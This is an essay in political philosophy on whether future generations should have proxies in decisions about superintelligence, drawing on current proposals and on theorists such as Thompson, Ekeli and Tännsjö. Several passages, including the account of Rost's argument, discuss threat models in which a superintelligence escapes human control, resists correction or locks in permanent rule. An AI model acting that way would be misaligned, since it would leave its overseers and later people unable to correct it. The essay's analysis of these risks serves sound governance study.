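# Representing future generations in deliberation over superintelligence

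## The decision on superintelligence and the people who cannot join it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field. None exists yet, but many leading AI companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade, and whether they should is now a public question. Many of the people with the most at stake have not been born, so they cannot vote, sign a petition or testify to a committee. A superintelligence that went very well or very badly would shape the life of everyone born after it, or determine whether anyone is born at all. One suggested remedy is to appoint proxies, who are living people or offices whose job is to speak or act for future people. "Future people" means everyone who will or might live after the decision but has not been born when it is made.

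The decision can go four ways. A state, or many states together, may reach a verdict to

- build superintelligence, leaving developers free to go ahead under whatever rules already bind them;
- delay it until a set date or event, after which the way is open;
- allow it on conditions, so that nobody may build until someone has shown, for instance, that the system will stay under human control;
- forbid it, with no date or test that would lift the ban.

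Actual proposals tend to mix these. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in July 2026 that they had to choose between "governing by design" and "drifting by default". A government that drifts on superintelligence isn't really abstaining, because companies keep building while it decides.

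### Where the public decision stands

The best-known call for a decision is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. It seeks a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, from opposite ends of American politics. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that over 133,000 people have signed and that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, debated a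 moratorium in early 2026.

The Statement would allow superintelligence on conditions, although it uses the word "prohibition". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. People can sign it as a ban if they think scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe, or as a short delay if they expect agreement in five years. The Statement doesn't specify who would certify the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough.

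In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently outlaw systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on less capable systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to work on such systems.

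An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. This is a much lower threshold than far exceeding humans at nearly everything, and a proxy who favoured a ban under one definition might oppose it under the other. Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced the bill, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass.

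The most recent international move came on 23 November 2026, when Guterres asked UN member states at a summit in Barbados to agree on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), the framework's elements include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency. Guterres said the purpose was "not to stop innovation". He was calling for conditions on advanced AI in general, which would not by themselves produce a decision on superintelligence.

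Those who want to build superintelligence have an advantage because nothing yet stops them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. In September, President Trump had brought several top executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

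### Who has a seat

None of these proposals gives future people a representative. Under the Statement's two conditions, the decision rests with scientists and the public, and only the living public's support can be measured. The preamble, which thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, includes "potential human extinction" in a list of dangers that starts with economic obsolescence, but it does not mention anyone unborn. Extinction is the largest loss that future people could suffer, if people who never come to exist can suffer a loss at all. Sanders and Casar, in their summary, provide for a single advisory board of artificial intelligence experts, who would give scientific and technical advice.

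Seats at the UN belong to countries. Guterres told the July meeting that "every country has a seat at the table" for the first time, and he later noted that 111 of the countries there had never before joined any discussion on AI. In Barbados he argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). This is close to the all-affected principle in political theory, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but Guterres applied it to countries, not to future generations. A government can speak for its citizens' descendants, but nothing in the proposed framework would oblige it to do so.

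Speakers invoke the future freely. When he introduced the bill in September 2026, Sanders said that a handful of technology executives should not write their own rules "when the future of humanity is at stake." Guterres closed his July speech by saying that people now living may be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist. His remark is more relevant to the question of proxies because it implies that later generations will lose a power that this one has. But neither man said what those generations would want, and a supporter of rapid development could use both lines unchanged.

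### How this differs from other long-term decisions

Governments already make choices that affect people not yet born, such as burying nuclear waste, running up public debt and building dams. Later generations inherit the consequences, but they normally also inherit a working society that can dig up the waste, renegotiate the debt or take down the dam. Superintelligence puts this power to change course at risk. Humanity could go extinct, or it could face lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot undo, such as permanent rule by a small group or by the AI system itself.

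Rost's paper has the most careful argument for why lock-in might follow even from a well-meant decision. He compares a superintelligence that has a limited role in government with bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts, which also hold power without being elected. Delegation to a central bank works because the legislature can watch the bank, judge its performance, and take the power back. A system far more capable than its overseers would understand them much better than they understood it, so the overseers could not reliably do any of these things. Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions, including accountability and corrigibility (the capacity of the governed to correct the system or shut it down), and finds structural failures on four. He thinks institutional design could deal with two of them. He sees no design fix for the other two, which are that citizens could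 not follow the system's reasons and that they would live permanently under a power they could not effectively contest. The safeguards also tend to fail together, because each relies on the same human ability to oversee the system.

This argument is conceptual. It concerns a system that does not exist and assumes that people would give it formal authority. Rost acknowledges that some of the technical problems may be easier than they now look. Still, even a modest chance of a mistake that cannot be corrected makes this choice different from a decision about a dam.

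A ban on superintelligence is easier to reverse than a decision to build it, because a later parliament can lift a ban but nobody can call back a superintelligence that has escaped control. The difference is smaller than it appears, though. Sanders and Casar want the United States to work toward preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, and a global regime strong enough to do that for a century might be hard to dismantle. Waiting also leaves people exposed to background risk, the yearly chance of disaster from other causes that continues until someone builds superintelligence. A pandemic or nuclear war during the wait could be as irreversible as losing control of a superintelligence.

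Unlike a dam, which changes the conditions in which later people live, a decision on superintelligence may determine what sort of beings they are. The declaration *Say No To Reckless AI*, which repeats the Statement's two conditions, warns of an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. It presents this as a reason to stop. But if some of the minds that come after a superintelligence are digital, or are humans changed beyond recognition, someone has to decide whether a proxy for future people speaks for them too.

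### Children, people born soon and possible people

Talk of "future generations" often runs together people whose situations are quite different.

Future people, in the sense used here, do not include children now alive. Those children cannot vote, but their parents can vote on their behalf to some extent, and a government can find out what is happening to them. Guterres's July speech included a pledge on AI and child safety, with testing and independent oversight for any system a child can use. Such a pledge protects users of today's products but does nothing for someone born in 2090.

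Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, and those born in the months after a decision on superintelligence will already have been conceived when it is made. Barring an immediate catastrophe, these future people will exist whichever option is chosen. A proxy for them has a role similar to that of an infant's guardian.

Possible people are those whose existence depends on which option is chosen. If one option leads to human extinction and another does not, they include everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Even if humanity survives on every option, they include nearly everyone born more than a few generations from now. No particular birth year marks where they begin, since even a child conceived two years after the decision may exist only because of it.

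### The non-identity problem

Who gets born depends on small accidents of timing. If a person's parents had met other partners, or conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Any choice big enough to change where people work and live will change these accidents on a vast scale. Derek Parfit, who named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded that later people often cannot say such a choice made them worse off, since without it they would not have existed.

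Suppose that in 2027 governments choose to build superintelligence at once rather than wait thirty years, and the system turns out to be tolerable but impossible to correct. A woman born in 2090 has enough to eat and a life she is glad to have, but she lives under rules that no human can change. She wants to complain about the decision. But if the governments had waited, the economy would have taken another path, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and someone else would have been born instead of her. The decision therefore did not make her worse off than she would have been. Yet most people feel that something went wrong in 2027, and that a proxy for future generations should have objected when the decision was made.

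The same problem arises if the governments wait. A man born in 2090 may die of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured decades earlier, but he cannot say that the delay harmed him, because he too would not have existed without it. So a proxy instructed to prevent harm to future people, where harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, would have little to say for or against waiting. Some philosophers reply that a person can be wronged without being made worse off, for example by being born into conditions that deny her something everyone is owed. If they are right, the woman in 2090 can complain that she had no say, but only if a separate argument shows that people are owed one.

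Two positions on whose good counts give different answers here. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Versions differ on which people count, and in models of when to launch superintelligence the term means that only people now alive do. On the impersonal view, good lives add to the value of an outcome even if the people who live them would otherwise never have existed. Someone who holds this view can say that waiting was the better choice in 2027 if the people alive in 2090 would have had better lives, even though they would have been different people.

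A rough calculation with round figures shows how much the narrow person-affecting count and the impersonal count can differ. If eight billion living people have an average of forty years left, they have 320 billion years of life ahead of them between them. If humanity would otherwise last ten thousand years at its present size, the total is about 80 trillion. Now suppose that launching a superintelligence carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The expected loss is 3.2 billion years of life on the person-affecting count and about 800 billion on the impersonal count, which is more than twice all the life that everyone on Earth has left. Taken alone, this loss would weigh heavily towards caution, but the impersonal count must also include the good lives that a safe superintelligence might make possible and the chance that humanity destroys itself while waiting.

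It is therefore unclear whether anyone can represent these people. Several countries have appointed commissioners for future generations, but a proxy cannot consult the people they represent or answer to them, and cannot identify possible people until the decision has been made. It is also unclear whether a proxy would favor building superintelligence or waiting. A US poll that the Future of Life Institute released alongside the Statement suggests that most living Americans would rather wait for proof of safety. There is little reason to appoint proxies who would only repeat that preference, and many of the people who now invoke future generations might want to exclude proxies who would press for building.

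## The view that future people are owed representatives

The case for proxies rests on a familiar democratic idea, that people should have some part in the decisions they will have to live with. It runs in four steps:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. A verdict on superintelligence will affect future people.
3. Future people cannot speak when governments reach that verdict.
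4. So someone now alive should speak for them.

The argument starts from the all-affected principle, whose defenders disagree about how far it reaches. On the political theorist Robert Goodin's version, which Zwarthoed quotes in *Political Representation of Future Generations* (2018), people have a right to take part if any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect their interests. This would give nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision. The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli prefers a narrower version. In *Constitutional Experiments* (2009), he limits the principle to people whose living conditions and prospects a decision seriously affects, and he treats it as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. He thinks the claim to a say is strongest when basic interests are at stake and others could dominate the people concerned. The narrower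 version is easier to defend, and it still covers decisions about superintelligence, since extinction and lock-in are serious on any reading. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, argue that the principle belongs to most theories of democracy, if not all. If they are right, a democrat would need a strong reason to reject it.

Whether the verdict "affects" future people depends partly on what the word means. Most writers mean that it changes something those people have an interest in, and in that sense it is hard to deny that the verdict affects them. Zwarthoed explains that the political theorist Ludvig Beckman uses a legal definition. On this definition, a law affects only the people whose rights and duties it fixes, and later generations can always change the laws they inherit.

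The third premise distinguishes future people from foreigners, whose governments can press their case when another country's decision harms them. Zwarthoed compares the exclusion of future people with the past exclusion of women and Black people from politics, which now looks like a deep injustice. She doesn't think people's absence is a good reason to leave them out.

The last step needs more argument than it usually gets. Ekeli accepts it only if representing future people is both possible and, all things considered, desirable. Some philosophers deny that it is possible, because future people can't appoint or dismiss a proxy. Zwarthoed also discusses a practical puzzle called the "Münchhausen problem of motivation", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Living people who care enough about the future don't need proxies, while those who care too little will probably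 choose proxies who also care too little.

Zwarthoed replies that a proxy can change what living people care about. A minister who must defend a bill to someone speaking for the people of 2090 will prepare an answer, and in doing so may come to take those people seriously. This is a plausible conjecture about psychology, but still a conjecture. Ekeli relies on the same mechanism but says it is an open question how far this would make decisions more future-oriented.

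### A right to a say, or a fairer result

The case for giving future people proxies rests on two arguments, which have different consequences. The argument from justice is that the living have duties to later generations, that democratic governments tend not to fulfil them, and that proxies would make governments fulfil more of them. The argument from democracy is that future people have a claim to some share of power over the decision, whatever is decided.

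Zwarthoed points out that proxies are only a means under the argument from justice. If an advisory commission secures the same outcome as seats in parliament, it is enough, and if the drawbacks of proxies outweigh their benefits, a government should abolish them. Under the argument from democracy, future people are due a fair share of power, which may mean proxies who can make law.

It is hard to say how large that share should be. If humanity lasts another ten thousand years at its present size, with lifespans of eighty years, future people would outnumber the living by 125 to 1. Zwarthoed notes that "one voice, one vote" could give the future far too much weight, and that a defender of proxies needs another principle to justify giving it less. She suggests that the all-affected principle could instead limit what the living majority may do, for example through a veto, without adding anyone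 to the electorate.

The argument from justice concerns how a verdict on superintelligence would affect later people, and theories of justice differ on how to judge those effects. John Rawls held that a society must save for its successors until it can sustain just institutions, after which further saving is optional. On that view, a rich country that declined to build superintelligence would probably not wrong later people by failing to leave them new cures and greater wealth, but a country that risked its institutions might well wrong them. Under a theory that requires each generation to do as much good as it can, the missing cures would be a serious loss.

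The argument from democracy concerns how the decision is made. By this argument, even a wise moratorium would be defective if officials agreed on it among themselves, with nobody speaking for future people. And a decision to build superintelligence could be legitimate despite the proxies' opposition, if they had a full hearing and a fair share of power. Someone who invokes future generations because they want a ban therefore has reason to be wary of this argument, since it supports representing future people without favoring any particular decision.

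### Presentism and Thompson's trustees

Both arguments gain force if democracies neglect the future. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, calls this tendency presentism, meaning a bias in the laws toward people now alive over people to come. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, traces it to four sources:

- People care more about near benefits and harms than distant ones, and a responsive government turns that preference into law.
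- Democratic theory treats the people who live under a law as its best judges, which in practice means present citizens.
- Officials hold power for a limited time and want to see results before they leave.
- Older people are a large group, and policy favours them over the young and the unborn.

Tobias Baumann, who writes on how to reduce future suffering, is sceptical of explanations that blame elections. He observes in *Representing future generations in the political process* (2020) that American presidents don't seem noticeably more interested in the long run in their second term, when they cannot be re-elected. This counts against the idea that re-election is the main problem, but less against Thompson's point about limited terms, because a president with four years left still wants to achieve visible results in that time.

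Thompson also sees some good in presentism, because it makes democracies less likely than other governments to sacrifice a living generation to a distant goal that some visionary has promised. This reluctance is useful when the promised benefits of a technology are enormous and everyone alive is asked to accept the risk.

Thompson proposes trusteeship as a remedy. The living cannot know what people in two centuries will want, and the non-identity problem makes it hard to say which individuals a policy has harmed. So Thompson would have the living protect later citizens' capacity to govern themselves and let those citizens decide how to use it. In his modest version, present citizens must leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have now. He adapts this from John Locke, who thought people could take land if they left "enough, and as good" for others.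 In his demanding version, the living must increase later citizens' control as far as they can without reducing their own.

A trustee considering superintelligence would ask whether people in 2090 could still reverse the decision. Launching a system that nobody can correct would fail even this modest test, however comfortable life under it may be. A woman born in 2090 could object to such a launch on the grounds that whoever was alive that year should have had the power to change the rules. This complaint avoids the non-identity problem because she need not show that the launch made her worse off. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would also fail the test unless a later parliament could repeal it.

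Extinction fits Thompson's theory less well, because the theory assumes that there will be later citizens living in a democratic state. If there are none, nobody has lost the capacity to vote. A trustee could answer that a democracy with no citizens hasn't survived, which seems a fair reading of the trustee's role. Still, anyone who thinks extinction is the main danger would do well to name it in the trustees' mandate.

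### From an advisory voice to a veto

*Enfranchising the future*, a 2019 survey of the field by Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, sorts the proposals by whether a proxy would work in courts, parliaments or independent offices. For a decision as large as this one, it is more useful to sort them by what the proxy could make a government do.

A proxy with only an advisory voice can publish reports and comment on bills, and ministers can ignore it. Most of the offices that countries have created are close to this end of the range. The advice would be more useful if the proxy had some evidence of what later people will think. Baumann describes a way to get it, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A government would regularly survey the public on whether its decisions from ten, twenty and thirty years earlier had been mistakes. It would also subsidise prediction markets, where people bet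 on the results of future surveys. An opponent of a bill could then cite the market odds that the public will regret it in 2046.

Baumann adds a financial incentive. Every citizen would receive shares in a security that pays out in a hundred years, and the payout would depend on how highly people then rate the previous century's conduct. The share price would rise whenever traders expected later people to approve, so living people would profit from acting well.

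Baumann also recognizes that a choice can shape the values of the people who later judge it. Suppose either of two ideologies, Red or Blue, could win permanently. Whichever wins, later people will hold that ideology and approve of the outcome, so their approval gives no reason to prefer either. Baumann suggests also measuring later people's well-being and whether they form their judgments freely, but that freedom would be very hard to measure if a superintelligence influenced what everyone believed. Extinction is a further problem for the markets, because nobody would be left to answer the survey or collect on a bet. The odds would therefore mostly reflect the futures in which humanity survived.

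A stronger power is to make the government justify its actions. Under Thompson's proposal for "posterity impact statements", a government would have to justify any action that reduced later citizens' capacity to govern themselves. It would have to defend before an independent authority its claim that the action was necessary to carry out the will of present citizens, and that no less restrictive action would do so at reasonable cost. A government that wanted to license superintelligence might have to explain why more limited AI systems could not find the same cures. But if companies don't need a licence, there may be no government action to justify.

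Some proposals would give representatives the power to delay decisions. Thompson's trustees could temporarily stop an act of the legislature or executive that would seriously damage future democratic capacity, and a court would then review their challenge. The German political scientist Tine Stein has proposed an ecological council that could delay bills. Parliament would elect its members for single nine-year terms. Ekeli objects that Stein doesn't say how long a delay could last, and that parties would probably elect their own allies to the council.

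Proxies with reserved seats would vote on legislation themselves. Thompson dislikes this idea because any number of seats is arbitrary, and he thinks that trying to make proxies look like ordinary representatives only draws attention to their lack of constituents. He would rather give trustees a separate role, like that of the tribunes in ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and defended the common people.

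The strongest power that representatives of future people could have is a veto. Zwarthoed describes a proposed "Senate for the long-term" that could block laws threatening the environment. A third of its members would be citizens picked at random, and the rest would be picked at random from a list drawn up by environmental organisations. The effect of a veto on a verdict about superintelligence depends on what companies are allowed to do when no law passes.

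### The restricted franchise and Ekeli's alternative

In 1996, the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed the best-known plan for reserved seats. Ekeli (2016) calls it the restricted franchise model and examines it at length in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*.

Only members of environmental groups and organisations, which Dobson calls the environmental sustainability lobby, could vote or stand in elections for the special representatives. The winners would sit in the ordinary legislature and could introduce bills and vote on them as other members do. Dobson doesn't specify a number of seats, so Ekeli assumes 5 or 10 per cent. The scheme is meant to give these representatives voters who will punish them for neglecting the future. Environmentalists stand in for future people, who can't vote, because they presumably care about later generations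 and know something about the threats to them.

Ekeli grants that such representatives could bring neglected issues and information into parliament, but he finds three problems. First, environmentalists would have two votes while everyone else had one, though Dobson suggests they might give up their ordinary vote. Second, the model settles in advance who speaks for the future, although other people care about it too and people reasonably disagree about what would serve it. Third, a small bloc can do little to stop a short-sighted majority except trade its votes on minor issues for support on important ones. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report that few people now find the proposal desirable or realistic.

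Deciding who may vote would be even harder for superintelligence. The special vote could go to members of groups that campaign against extreme risks from AI, or to medical charities that hope AI will cure diseases. Both could sincerely claim to care about people not yet born, and the choice between them would largely determine the verdict.

Ekeli has tried twice to do better. In 2005 he suggested giving every citizen a second vote, which would fill about 5 per cent of the seats with members of parties founded to protect future generations. This would remove the inequality between voters, but he concedes that people might use the second vote as short-sightedly as the first. His later proposal drops special representatives. Under what he calls sub-majority rules, any third of the legislature could postpone the enactment of a bill that threatened serious harm to later generations until after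 the next election, or force a referendum on it, to be held at least a year later and perhaps within two. The minority would first have to make a plausible case that the bill was harmful. The burden of proof would then shift to the minority's opponents, and a constitutional court would settle disputes.

Ekeli considers this power of delay a stronger check than a few reserved seats, because a determined third of legislators can slow the majority down, while a twentieth can only argue. That casts doubt on the usual ranking of seats above delay. He also acknowledges three problems with his proposal. If short-sighted legislators permanently hold more than two-thirds of the seats, the rest are too few to use the rules. A minority might claim to be protecting posterity when it simply dislikes a bill, although Ekeli expects courts and voters to deter the more blatant cases. The rules also let a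 minority obstruct a majority, to which he replies that the majority still makes the final decision.

Another problem is that Ekeli's rules delay laws, and companies don't currently need a new law to keep building superintelligence. A third of the legislature could hold up a bill that licensed superintelligence, but a different third could hold up a ban, arguing that later generations need the cures or the protection from pandemics it could provide. Ekeli discusses a similar dispute over nuclear power, where one side fears climate change and the other fears the risks of the plants. This doesn't trouble him, because more debate should help whichever side is right. But a two-year debate about banning superintelligence gives developers two more years to build it, so his rules would need a temporary halt on development during the debate.

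### Who would serve

In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022), Morten Byskov and Keith Hyams of the University of Warwick propose that a proxy for future generations is legitimate if we could reasonably expect those generations to approve of the representation, were they able to. They compare this with medicine, where a relative who decides for an unconscious patient must ask what the patient would have agreed to.

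Byskov and Hyams derive two tests from this. A proxy should have experienced the kind of harm that future people will face, and should be motivated to represent them fairly. Motivation is easy to fake, so they rely on psychological research suggesting that shared experience produces empathy and that empathy makes people want to help. They conclude that people already suffering from climate change should represent future generations on climate policy. One objection is that people in urgent need might favour quick relief, perhaps funded by debt that later generations must repay. They answer that the two groups' interests often coincide, since reducing inequality now also leaves later people less vulnerable.

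Their general standard applies to superintelligence better than their tests do, because nobody has lived under a superintelligence. People who have lived under a dictatorship know something about power they can't remove, and people with an incurable disease know the harm of a long wait for a treatment. Both groups have relevant experience, but they might well vote in opposite ways.

Another common suggestion is to have young people represent future generations. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey find mixed evidence on whether the young care more about the future than the old do, and any overlap between the interests of young and future people shrinks for those born centuries from now. They see more promise in proxies who, somewhat like jurors, are independent, have a narrow mandate, and make judgments that indicate what the absent group would decide. These proxies are usually experts, but expertise in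 law or climate science doesn't settle who counts as a future person or how to weigh future people's interests against those of the living.

Thompson leans toward an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen more or less at random, which he thinks would resemble future citizens more closely than a panel of experts would. He was impressed by how well such an assembly in British Columbia mastered the technical details of electoral reform. But random selection doesn't guarantee concern for the future. Zwarthoed mentions a 2002 citizens' jury on climate policy in Maryland, where five of the eighteen members opposed American entry into the Kyoto treaty.

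A national proxy also raises the question of which future people it would serve. Thompson argues that borders matter less the further ahead one looks, because a country's future citizens may descend from people now living anywhere. Lawrence and Reder apply the all-affected principle internationally, and think it could justify extending the democratic community to future generations and giving them proxies. They look to human rights for values that such proxies could share across borders. This argument suits superintelligence well, since one country's launch could determine the future of every other. But Thompson noted in 2010 that member states had always blocked formal proposals for a UN guardian of future generations.

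### Whether irreversibility makes the case stronger

Most of this literature developed in response to environmental problems, and International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) still concentrates on climate change and environmental damage. The literature already covers irreversible harm. A later parliament can rewrite a pension scheme, but Thompson counted damage to the atmosphere among the harms that almost certainly cannot be undone.

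The risk of lock-in sets superintelligence apart and weakens Beckman's legal reading of the all-affected principle, which relies on each generation's power to change the laws it inherits. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report that he also argues that only people alive in the future can enforce future laws, so the dead cannot really bind anyone. But a superintelligence could outlast the people who built it and go on enforcing their rules. Someone who doubts that today's climate policy affects future people in the legal sense should find it harder to doubt that a launch leading to lock-in does.

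Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, distinguishes having a say in particular laws and policies from having the power to determine the rules of the political framework. He disputes that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations in democratic decisions. One can agree with him about ordinary legislation and still object to launching a superintelligence that would fix the framework permanently, since later people would never have the power to determine it. That objection doesn't by itself show that they need a representative, because a constitutional rule against handing over power irrevocably might protect them just as well.

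In another respect the case is weaker than for climate. Critics say we know too little about future people to speak for them, and Thompson answers that we can safely assume they won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. From that assumption, a proxy on climate policy can infer roughly which way to push. On superintelligence, the same assumption could support either side, since an end to chronic disease is one of the main things supporters of superintelligence hope for. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the claim that someone should speak for future people, but what that person should say is much less clear than it is for climate.

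For that reason it supports some powers better than others. Ekeli's argument for precaution requires only that the consequences are uncertain, that the people at risk have no voice, and that a substantial minority sincerely fears for them. A proxy who can delay a launch and demand reasons for it does not have to know the right verdict, but a proxy with a veto may have to act as though they do. Timing also matters more with superintelligence, because a proxy appointed after an irreversible launch would have nothing left to decide, while a climate commissioner appointed ten years late can still influence the next budget.

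## The view that future people can be considered but not represented

Some philosophers think nobody is entitled to act in the name of future people, as a proxy with the power to delay a launch would. Most of them accept that a parliament deciding on superintelligence should consider future people, which means weighing what would be good or bad for them. To represent future people, someone must also act in their name, with a standing that in some way comes from them. A judge in a custody case, for example, considers the child's welfare without representing the child as a lawyer would.

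The sceptics have several objections to representation, and an answer to one does little to meet the others.

### Authorization and accountability

Iñigo González-Ricoy, co-author of the 2019 survey of proposals for proxies, sets out an objection to representing future people in *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025). If representation means attributing a parliament's acts to its constituents, those constituents must have authorized it and must be able to hold it to account. Citizens who dislike a law can still regard it as something their country did through them, because they helped choose the legislators and can vote them out. Future people can't authorize a parliament or hold it to account. If a commissioner for future generations consented to launching a superintelligence in 2027, it would be absurd to tell a woman born in 2090 that she had therefore consented too.

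Defenders of proxies reply with looser accounts of representation. On one account that González-Ricoy describes, a representative only needs to be recognized by an audience, such as a court that agrees to hear her as the voice of an absent party. On another, shared interests are enough, so the youngest people alive might stand for the unborn. Maija Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, adds the idea of a "representative claim". Anyone who says publicly what future people need is making such a claim, and others can then dispute it. Ludvig Beckman (2025), who is otherwise sceptical about including future generations, argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* that some representative claims are legitimate by democratic standards although nobody authorized them.

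The philosopher André Santos Campos thinks such accounts mistake resemblance for representation. In *Representing the Future* (2020), he gives the example of a school council, whose members may closely resemble the teachers, pupils and parents but still have no power to represent the school in its dealings with outsiders. He also worries that a proxy for people who don't exist could attribute almost any wish to them.

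How much this matters depends on what the proxy does. Someone who signs a consent form for an unconscious patient needs more authority than someone who asks the surgeon to wait. Beckman's reply is therefore more plausible for a proxy who demands reasons or delays a launch than for one whose approval would count as future people's agreement.

### Whether the living govern future people

In his paper, Beckman responds to the Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries, who argues in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023) that today's decisions govern future people, so the demands of democratic legitimacy apply, but that nobody can meet those demands because future people cannot authorize anything. Beckman rejects both claims. He argues that governing people requires de facto authority, roughly the position of someone whose commands people generally follow, and that imposing burdens on them is neither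 sufficient nor necessary. He thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have such authority over another, so democratic legitimacy does not require anyone to speak for future people, though someone might legitimately do so.

In an earlier paper, *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (2021), Gosseries was closer to Beckman. He holds that ruling people means both laying down rules for them and enforcing those rules. A state can punish a citizen for something she did abroad when she comes home, or seize the house she left behind. Nothing similar works across centuries, since today's police cannot arrest someone who breaks the law in 2190. The nearest equivalent is to deprive later people of the means to break a rule. Gosseries thinks opponents of some kinds of AI research are trying to do this, though he admits that calling it enforcement stretches the word. A ban on superintelligence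 might work this way if the necessary factories and skills disappeared under it.

Yet Gosseries doubted even then that enforcement should settle who deserves a say. Destroying an island keeps people off it more surely than a law against landing there. He asks why a rule about the colour of future ice creams should require legitimacy when a decision about whether humanity survives should not. He thinks lock-in and extinction are so large that they would call for involving future people if that were possible. The requirement still applies even though involving them is impossible, so fewer decisions are legitimate.

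Beckman's position, like his legal reading of the all-affected principle, is hardest to defend if a superintelligence keeps enforcing its builders' rules after they die. If it instead escaped their control and pursued its own aims, later people would live under its authority, and Beckman could say that the builders had harmed them without governing them. If it killed everyone, there would be nobody to govern. Only a test based on the size of the effect, as Gosseries suggests, covers all three outcomes.

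### Tännsjö's argument that we do not affect remote people

*Future People, the All Affected Principle*, a 2007 paper by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, begins with an argument that seems to refute the all-affected principle. According to this argument, political decisions affect future people, but nobody can include them in a decision, so the principle demands the impossible. Defenders of proxies usually answer that representatives can take part instead. Tännsjö rejects this because the representatives would not be accountable to anyone. He defends the principle by denying that political decisions affect people who will live several generations from now.

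He divides future people into three groups:

- Necessary people will exist whichever way the decision goes. After a couple of generations a major political decision leaves hardly any, and those few probably live somewhere so isolated that the decision makes no real difference to them.
- Actual people will exist because of the decisions that people in fact make. Because of the non-identity problem, he thinks those decisions make them neither better nor worse off.
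- Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone another way. They never will exist, and Tännsjö finds it hard to see how anyone can affect them.

He allows that an individual act can harm a future person, as when someone hides a can of poisoned food and a stranger eats it generations later. But he thinks such cases have little relevance to political decisions, which change who is born.

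The best reply treats future people as a class. Tännsjö has heard it several times at conferences, with nuclear waste as the example. Whoever lives near the waste in three centuries will have an interest in not being poisoned, so burying it unsafely affects that interest. González-Ricoy's version assigns rights to future persons as a type, meaning human beings in general, rather than to particular individuals.

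Tännsjö answers that anyone living near the waste, if her life is worth living, should be glad that people buried it the way they did, because otherwise she would not exist. He doubts that these people can share an interest that none of them has individually. This answers the claim about interests well, but the claim about rights less well. A landlord owes a safe flat to the next tenant, whoever that is. If the ceiling falls on her, she has a complaint even if a safer flat would have cost more and gone to someone else. Likewise, the woman born in 2090 under rules that nobody can change may have a complaint even though she would not exist without the launch.

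The class reply fails, however, when a verdict might prevent anyone from being born. The landlord's duty to the next tenant is no reason to keep the building standing if there will never be another tenant. Likewise, a right that belongs to whoever is alive in 2090 can be violated only if somebody is alive then. To object to extinction on behalf of future people, a defender of the class reply would have to say that the class itself has an interest in having members, and no particular person has that interest.

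Tännsjö considers the same case, imagining a choice between a future with no people, one with a few extremely happy people and one with many moderately happy people. Whichever the living choose, no future person will be inclined to protest on her own behalf. His version of the all-affected principle therefore gives future people no say in whether future people will exist. The living would have a say, since extinction would kill them.

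Treating future people as a class therefore supports a proxy who opposes lock-in, but not one who opposes extinction, even though extinction is the far greater loss on the impersonal view. Tännsjö can still condemn extinction because, as a total utilitarian, he judges acts by the total well-being they produce and thinks an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. But this only gives living people a moral reason to avoid extinction. It doesn't give anyone a claim to a representative.

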